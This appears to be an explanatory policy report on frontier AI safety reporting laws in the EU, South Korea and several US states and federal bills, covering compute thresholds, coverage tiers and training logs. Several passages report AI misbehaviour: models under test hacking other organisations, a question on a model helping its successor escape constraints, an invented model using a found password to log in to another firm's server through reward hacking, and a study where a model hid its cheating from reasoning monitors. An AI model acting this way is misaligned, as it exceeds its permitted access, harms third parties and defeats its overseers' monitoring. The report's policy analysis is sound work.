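# Mandatory safety reporting for frontier AI developers, and whether it would slow research

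## What these laws ask for and which are in force

Frontier AI safety reporting laws apply to the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Depending on the law, a company must document how it trained and tested a model, publish an account of the risks it looked for, tell an authority when something goes badly wrong, or satisfy an outsider that the model is safe enough. Such duties are in force in the European Union, South Korea and California. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. The United States has no such federal law, though several bills are before Congress.

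The laws differ over whom they cover, but most US texts start from how much computation was used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, is typical. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later substantial changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, so a duty can begin before there is any product to inspect. EU law calls roughly the same group of models "general-purpose models with systemic risk".

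### How developers train, test and release a model

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts as a very large set of random numbers called parameters or weights. In the first and longest phase of training, a program feeds the model passages of text, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the parameters to make its next guess slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later phases use examples of good answers, and then tasks such as repairing software, where the program reinforces whatever behaviour led to success. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, so they can return to an earlier one if a run goes wrong.

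Staff have to test a model to find out what it can do, because nobody programs its abilities in line by line, and some come as a surprise. An evaluation might ask the model expert questions about virology, or test whether it can break into a simulated computer network. Other testers try to persuade it to answer requests it normally refuses. An outsider can't learn much from a score without knowing how many attempts the testers allowed, what tools they gave the model, whether its safeguards were on, and which checkpoint they used, because the result depends heavily on these conditions.

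A company can release a model through its own servers, where it can filter and monitor requests, or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download, which no one can undo. Before release, the company may use the finished model internally for weeks or months, out of public view, to write code or help build its successor.

Outsiders can learn something by testing a released product. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, recently got four widely used chatbots to draw up attack plans, each in under 12 hours. The GAO said that the details were not novel, but that the chatbots took hours to produce plans that could have taken weeks or months, and that they could also suggest ideas or methods that basic research would not readily have turned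 up. But this kind of test requires a product that investigators can log in to, so it cannot be done on a model that is still in training, and it does not reveal what the company's own tests found.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models under test had hacked other organisations. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published a letter asking the Speaker of the House for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, and House Democrats sent OpenAI a list of 23 questions. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Only OpenAI could answer that. The victim of an intrusion may notice it, but the developer holds the logs that show which model was responsible and what it was doing. Without a legal duty to report, legislators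 have to rely on developers to answer voluntarily.

### Four duties that the debate runs together

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a package of model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing assessments. Supporters and critics tend to argue about such packages as a whole. It helps to consider each requirement separately, and an invented case makes this easier.

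Suppose a company called Marlow trains a model, Marlow 3, from January to April. In May, its testers switch off the safeguards and find that the model gives more help than they expected with one step in making a dangerous pathogen. Marlow's engineers start using the model for their own programming the same month. In July, the company releases it to the public with filters on biology questions. In September, a copy left running overnight on an internal coding job finds a password it was not meant to have and logs in to another firm's server.

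From January, Marlow would have to keep records of where its data came from, how it set up the training run and what it changed during the run. For the May test, it would record the checkpoint, the tools, the number of attempts, the result, and who decided to go ahead and why. It would not have to share these records outside the company. They would help later, for instance in September, when an investigator wants to know whether the model that logged in to the server is the one tested in May.

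A duty to publish applies in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Trahan's office summarises it, every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report, before or at release, on the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It could black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, meaning the rules by which they find and reduce severe risks. A publishing duty settles little about safety. Marlow could satisfy it by reporting that its model helped with pathogen work and that it released the model anyway, behind filters of uncertain strength.

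The September login raises the duty to notify, which requires a developer to report certain events to an authority by a legal deadline. Whether Marlow must report depends on the definition of an incident. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds: theft of or unauthorised access to the parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. Marlow's lawyers would probably spend most of their time on "loss of control". The deception item excludes behaviour inside an evaluation designed to provoke it, so if Marlow 3 had lied to its testers in May as part of such a test, that alone would not be an incident.

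Demonstrating safety would require much more of Marlow. The company would have to argue that its filters, monitoring and customer checks together make the pathogen risk low enough for release, support each step with evidence, and submit the argument to someone who could reject it. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Unlike the other duties, it requires a standard for "low enough". The FRONTIER Act's standard is that mitigation must be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licensed outside body, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would continuously judge whether the very largest developers meet that standard.

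Even so, the bill stops short of requiring a licence. The summary from Trahan's office describes no approval that a developer must obtain before release. To halt a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk and justify it at any hearing. Under a full duty to demonstrate safety, the developer would carry the burden of proof, and missing or inconclusive evidence would count against release. I think this difference in who must prove what is roughly what separates a reporting law from a permit system.

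A reporting law leaves the burden of proof with the government, whereas a permit system moves it to the developer. An objection to permits is therefore not an objection to a law that only requires reports. Such a law also does not guarantee that anything is safe.

### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act has the broadest set of duties, listed in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not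 exempt its developer from these further duties. The European Commission also requires providers to notify it when they learn that a model still in development belongs to the most advanced class.

On 10 July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out how a company can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes its complaint that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with the Act. Of the instruments now in operation, the Code's safety and security chapter comes closest to a duty to demonstrate safety, because signatories must explain to the Commission's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

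For the first year the AI Office could only talk to companies, but since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to compel them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The office started with the mildest of these, sending formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

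The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, reports a spokesperson as saying that the Commission has sent only requests for information and that formal proceedings are possible in December or January. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* therefore seems premature in calling this an investigation. The underlying dispute is over when the Act applies. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. No court has yet ruled on that reading, which matters because the incidents that worry governments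 most have happened before release.

The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and requires all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It is milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it does not make developers prove that a model is safe enough. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's model closely. Trahan's office lists Illinois SB 315 as a closely related frontier-safety statute, but its summary doesn't include the start date or the enforcing body, so a developer would need to check the Act itself for both.

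South Korea's AI Basic Act only just belongs with these laws. Most of it concerns industrial policy, the labelling of AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring. But one article requires operators of systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. It does not require them to publish the results.

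| Instrument | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main duties | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models have a transition period | Records, public summary of training content, incident notification, risk assessment and reduction | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary | A detailed way to meet the Act, including reasons for accepting remaining risk | None of its own; the AI Office enforces the Act |
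| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published framework and transparency reports, incident notification | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Published framework and transparency reports, incident notification | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
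| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; start date to be taken from the Act | Frontier-safety duties related to California's and New York's | To be taken from the Act |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period on fines | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT |

### The federal government

The federal government required reporting before any state did. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order required companies training models above a compute threshold to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of their adversarial tests. The department proposed a rule for regular reports in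 September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

Trump's own measures are voluntary. Legis1, a site that covers congressional business, reports that he signed an order around the start of June 2026 setting up a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models. In September, he reached a legally nonbinding accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord allowed for the possibility of future regulation but dealt largely with voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

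The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace developers' promises with legal duties. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that they split up the draft because it would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows its referral that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

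Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. A search of public reports up to 4 December found no such hearing, though one may have taken place. The bill has not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

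The rewrite would also change how the bill treats state law, the subject of much of the dispute. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. For developers, the choice between the two versions determines whether a federal act would replace the state duties in the table or add to the stricter ones.

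The Senate has made less progress. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs its Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by late September and that the committee would not act before the election. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing the leadership for a vote on a separate AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

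Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties much like the FRONTIER Act's: testing, published safety plans and model reports, incident reports to the Commerce Department, and regular review by registered outside evaluators. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The two proposals differ most over how the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a halt, which the developer could then contest. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. This gives developers more protection against a mistaken order but slows the response when the danger is real. Anthropic also has an interest in the bill's terms because the law would regulate it.

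The November election changed who will decide among these texts. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither margin is enough to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so a safety law will need Republican support and probably Trump's signature. AP reports that there is no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation, and no agreement on whether federal rules should displace state rules.

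Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December that he will bring back his bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He opposes a proposed three-year block on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

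## Deciding which developers and projects are covered

Legislators want to cover models that could do great harm, but nobody can measure a model's potential for harm before training. They therefore use the computation that went into the model, the developer's revenue, or its spending on AI as proxies. Some laws exempt universities, pure research or openly published models.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of business users. American laws and proposals set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and usually make the number of duties depend on the company's size.

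### Adding money to the test

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. The first covers every frontier developer, whatever its size. The second covers large frontier developers, which have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The third covers very large ones, which have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. These are totals over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month, so a developer can reach the $1 billion threshold by spending an average of about $334 million a year. Developers in the first tier would publish reports on their models and give notice of incidents. Audits would start at the second tier and continuous outside assessment at the third.

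The totals include a company's affiliates, which stops a developer from splitting its accounts among subsidiaries. But the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which looks like a drafting error. The coverage test also does not measure what a system can do, although Saxena describes the bill as setting obligations on that basis.

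Most duties under California's SB 53 apply only to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Spending doesn't count, so a company with $200 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not in California. SB 53 originally used computation alone to determine which developers were covered. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis of *SB 53*.

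Any of these figures will become outdated, and the two texts handle this differently. Under the federal bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Under the same clause, the Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for gains in efficiency. These requirements conflict, because if better methods made a dangerous model possible at 3 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

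In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's coverage each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training computation meets the first criterion fairly well because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

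### Estimating the computation

For an ordinary language model the estimate needs only two numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns to predict. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. That is about two-thirds of the EU threshold and 6% of the American one. Training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, which is above both thresholds.

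A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

The formula estimates computation reasonably well for the first phase of training but poorly for later phases. In reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks, generating the attempts also takes computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, relay industry estimates that the later phases had grown from about 1% of the total to between 10% and 20%, and many observers expected further growth. If the later phases made up 20% of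 the total, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the first phase would finish at about 1.1 × 10^26, over the American threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a legal definition has to settle. These include whether to count computation spent generating artificial training data, and whether to count the repeated part of a run twice if it crashes and engineers restart it from a checkpoint. Another is whether to count an experimental technique that used a great deal of computation and improved nothing. States may answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the answers that keep it below.

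### Classifying four projects

Four invented projects show how the tests work together.

A university lab trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. A start-up with no revenue spends $1.2 billion a year for three years, trains the dense trillion-parameter model described above, and publishes its parameters. An academic group downloads that model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small specialised collection, in this case 1 billion tokens of chemistry papers. The fourth developer is Marlow, the company from the earlier example, now with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

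| Project | Training computation | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | 8.4 × 10^22 | Outside | Outside | Outside the systemic-risk rules |
| Start-up without revenue | 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer, lowest tier | Frontier developer, but not large | Systemic risk, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Academic group | 6 × 10^21, added to the original 1.2 × 10^26 | Unclear | Probably outside, though lawyers differ | Outside; the original provider keeps its duties |
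| Marlow | Above 10^26 | Very large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Systemic risk, if it offers the model in the EU |

The university lab needs no exemption, because it would have to use about 1,200 times as much computation to reach the American threshold. An exemption would matter to a national laboratory or a consortium of universities with a publicly funded supercomputer. The EU Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The act has since been amended, so a university would need to check whether the exclusion still applies.

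The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no exemption for universities, research or open models, so a consortium that crossed the 10^26 threshold would be a frontier developer. But the bill's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. The consortium could therefore send its model to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report.

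The start-up is a harder case. It has spent $3.6 billion, well past the second tier's $1 billion threshold, but it stays in the lowest tier because the bill also requires a minimum revenue. Marlow could train an identical model and face annual audits and continuous assessment. Once the start-up's sales over three years pass $50 million, it moves up a tier, even if its model hasn't changed. Legislators added revenue tests to protect small firms, not companies that can spend $1.2 billion a year. A test based on spending alone would close this gap and still exclude nearly every small business.

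### The academic group and its fine-tuned model

A group that fine-tunes a trillion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens uses about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 1/20,000 of the original training run. Whether the group is a frontier developer depends on whether the original run counts toward its compute total.

The federal bill counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the total for the group's finished model is more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Since fine-tuning is a form of training, the group has arguably trained a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which could mean only the computing power the entity itself used. On that reading, the group falls far below the threshold. The sponsors probably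 intended this narrower reading, though a university's lawyer would want it stated in the bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, as saying that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced systems.

California's wording is better. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that only the developer's own use counts. But commentators have not settled whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must also count the computing power used to train the original. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative across initial training and later fine-tuning. Lawfare warns that on a cumulative reading,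 Airbnb might technically count as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen, an open Chinese model, for customer service.

If only a company's own computation counts, however, application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open models and deploy systems at or near the frontier with little oversight, according to Lawfare. As a compromise, Lawfare suggests keeping the cumulative count for the model but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

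The EU uses a proportion instead. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For the start-up's model, a third is 4 × 10^25 operations, or training on nearly 7 trillion further tokens. The academic group's 1 billion tokens are clearly below the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold, which the committee's analysis of the bill gives as 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning on a model the bill already covered.

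Under either rule, the academic group could tell whether it is covered, which it cannot do under the federal text. Both rules rely on the computation a modifier used, which is a poor guide to the danger it added, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Still, applying the lowest tier's duties to everyone who fine-tunes a large open model would cover a great many people who have not removed any safeguards. Trahan is reportedly rewriting the federal bill, so its lack of a clear rule would be easy to fix.

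Under the bill, an emergency order against the start-up's model would normally extend to versions that anyone made by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. An independent group could apparently hold a model the order covers without having to obey the order.

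### Why the computation threshold weakens

All of this assumes that computation tracks danger reasonably well. It did so best when developers improved models mainly by enlarging the first phase of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1 was much better than other models at mathematics and programming, and that it improved further when given more time to think. A training threshold does not count that extra computation, because it happens when someone uses the model. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

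More efficient training methods have a similar effect. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer who needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations today could match the result with less than 10^26 in about three months, and with 1.5 × 10^25 in three years. The American duties would not apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even though its ability would be the same.

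Distillation is even quicker. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens generated by the start-up's trillion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. If the law counts only the computation used to train the student, the student falls below both thresholds.

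The EU Act's recitals, however, count the computation used to generate synthetic training data toward the total. The teacher uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. Adding these puts the student over the EU threshold. The federal bill's definition of a frontier model does not mention such data, but its emergency orders would also cover later models trained substantially on the outputs of the model under the order. New York's 2025 text explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

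A large company that distils its own model remains covered by the law, but the smaller model may not be. If Marlow distilled Marlow 3 into a cheap version below 10^26 operations, Marlow would still be a large frontier developer, but it would owe no transparency report on the cheap version, which might well have more users. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to report on each new foundation model they released. Legislators later narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold.

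A fixed threshold also covers too many developers over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, including some that are years behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with little technical staff would then spend their time on the wrong firms. No exact count exists of the models above either threshold, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used in training. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates it from public information, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025 and far fewer above 10^26. The current numbers are certainly higher.

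### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start by deciding which companies are covered. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover the start-up, which spends $1.2 billion a year, but neither academic project. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

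Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for basing coverage on a company's spending rather than a model's properties, partly for practical reasons. Legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier, which they put at five to ten in the United States, changes more slowly than the list of models. They also argue that rules tied to the properties of a single large model would miss some dangers. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills don't usually change after they leave the factory.

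If a law covered any model that shows a dangerous ability, instead of relying on stand-ins, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. That objection seems decisive for a reporting law, whose purpose is to get developers to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a separate objection, that researchers still disagree about how to measure these abilities.

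A developer could also evade a company test by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They also allow for combined tests, such as requiring both a model above 10^26 and a certain level of spending. The FRONTIER Act combines the two by using computation to determine which developers are covered and spending to determine the level at which they are covered. It still has one weakness of the model-based approach, since a company that spent $10 billion on efficient models, each just under 10^26, would not be covered.

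The more serious problem for a company test is that a cheap model could still be dangerous. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a $1 billion spending test would miss most of their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The July 2025 version of SB 53 left the problem to the legislature. If the Attorney General found that poorer or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have to report this to the legislature with a proposal, but he could not extend the law to them himself.

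## Recording how a model was trained

Engineers who train large models already keep a training log, because a run lasts for months and they need to trace the cause when it fails. The log consists of measurements that the software records automatically, saved copies of the model, and staff notes. Neither the EU nor California requires frontier developers to keep a complete log. The EU requires a written description of how the developer trained the model, and California's frontier AI law requires less than that.

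### What a training log can hold

In Marlow's September incident, Marlow 3 found a password and logged in to another firm's server. An investigator would want to know whether training taught the model to behave this way, and whether anyone at Marlow noticed. Answering those questions would draw on most of the information a log can hold.

The log would first record where each collection of training data came from, when Marlow obtained it, and what Marlow's filters removed. These entries could help explain the May test, in which the model gave unexpected help with a pathogen. If Marlow meant to filter out laboratory protocols but one collection went in unfiltered, that collection is a likely source of the ability, and Marlow can leave it out of the next model's data. The entries also help show whether the training text contained questions that testers later asked the model. If so, a high score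 may reflect memory more than skill.

The record also includes the code version and the settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. Without them, nobody can repeat any part of the run or confirm that Marlow 3 was trained the way Marlow describes. A count of the chips in use and the hours they ran gives the total computation, which determines whether the legal thresholds apply. The count can also expose a run that Marlow left out of its records, because it would show chips in use when no run was recorded.

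The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and engineers plot it throughout the run. A sudden jump usually means a fault in the machines, the data or the settings. The loss is a poor warning of danger because it averages over all kinds of text, so a model can become much better at one narrow task, such as finding flaws in software, while the loss hardly changes.

Checkpoints make up for this because an investigator can run tests on them later. If the February checkpoint ignores stray passwords and the April one uses them, the model learned to do so between the two, and the investigator needs to search only those two months of entries.

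In this case the answer would probably be in the reinforcement learning records, especially the reward rules a program uses to score the model's attempts at tasks. Suppose attempts at Marlow's coding tasks got full marks whenever the finished software worked, and some of the practice machines had passwords left in their files. A model that used the passwords would finish more tasks, and training would strengthen the habit. No one could tell from the finished parameters where the habit came from, but someone with the tasks, the reward rule and a sample of the attempts could find out fairly quickly.

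The log should also record whether the reward rule scored the model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention. Anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning therefore needs to know whether its training included such a penalty.

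The log should also record when staff restart a run from an older checkpoint, drop a batch of data or change a reward rule, along with who was responsible and why. It should include faults, such as a scoring program that passed wrong answers for a week. An investigator could then tell whether Marlow's safety training ran as planned, and whether an engineer had raised the password problem in March and been overruled.

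### Logbooks that anyone can read

Meta published an early example in 2022 with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its engineers kept a logbook while they trained the model on 992 chips, and released the logbook with the research paper. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a different method of adjusting the parameters partway through, saw little progress and changed back. A developer describing the run to a regulator afterwards could leave out all of this without saying anything false.

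More recent projects publish far more. The Allen Institute for AI, which released Olmo 3 in November 2025, published the model's training data, code and checkpoints from each stage. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, posts each experiment's aim and plan on a public page before running it, so readers can compare what the researchers intended with what they did. Its account of training a 32-billion-parameter model describes repeated jumps in the loss and a change to the model's design partway through.

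These projects show that a research team can keep a detailed log while it works, but none of the three had much commercial value to protect, so they don't show that a frontier company could publish one. They were also small by current standards. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about 1% of the American threshold.

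### What the EU requires

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must hold. Providers of freely licensed open models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the list into a form. It recommends 400 words on the stages of training, the techniques and what the developer designed the model to optimise for, and another 200 on how and why the developer made its key design choices. Further fields cover how the provider obtained, selected and filtered its data. The provider must also record for the AI Office the amount of computation used in training, to two significant figures, and the length of training in calendar days and chip-days.

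The form has no field for loss curves, checkpoints, individual reward rules, restarts or faults. Marlow could cover four months of training in 600 words and leave out the week when its scoring program was broken, unless the fault counted as a key design choice. Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place the model on the EU market. For Marlow 3 that would be July, about three months after training ended, so Marlow could write all of it from memory.

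The provider keeps most of the form in its own files. The AI Office must state a legal basis when it asks for an item, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. It can also request additional information, which could include a training log, but this power is of little use if Marlow never kept one.

Developers of models with systemic risk must record more. The Code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires them to describe the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards in detail, and to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. After a serious incident, they must also supply a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to it and the factors behind those outputs. This requirement is probably the strongest reason in current law to keep a real training log. Marlow would struggle to explain the September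 login without its reinforcement-learning records, but the Code leaves Marlow to foresee that it will need them.

A company can also satisfy Annex XI without the form. Meta will have to do this because it refused to sign the Code. So will xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover all stages of training, from the first phase to the final fine-tuning. Openly released models need a summary too. Providers must name large public datasets, describe their web crawlers, and list the internet domains that make up the top 10% by amount of content scraped, with a lower requirement for small firms. If they trained on text generated by another company's model, they must name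 that model if it is on the EU market, which would reveal some distillation.

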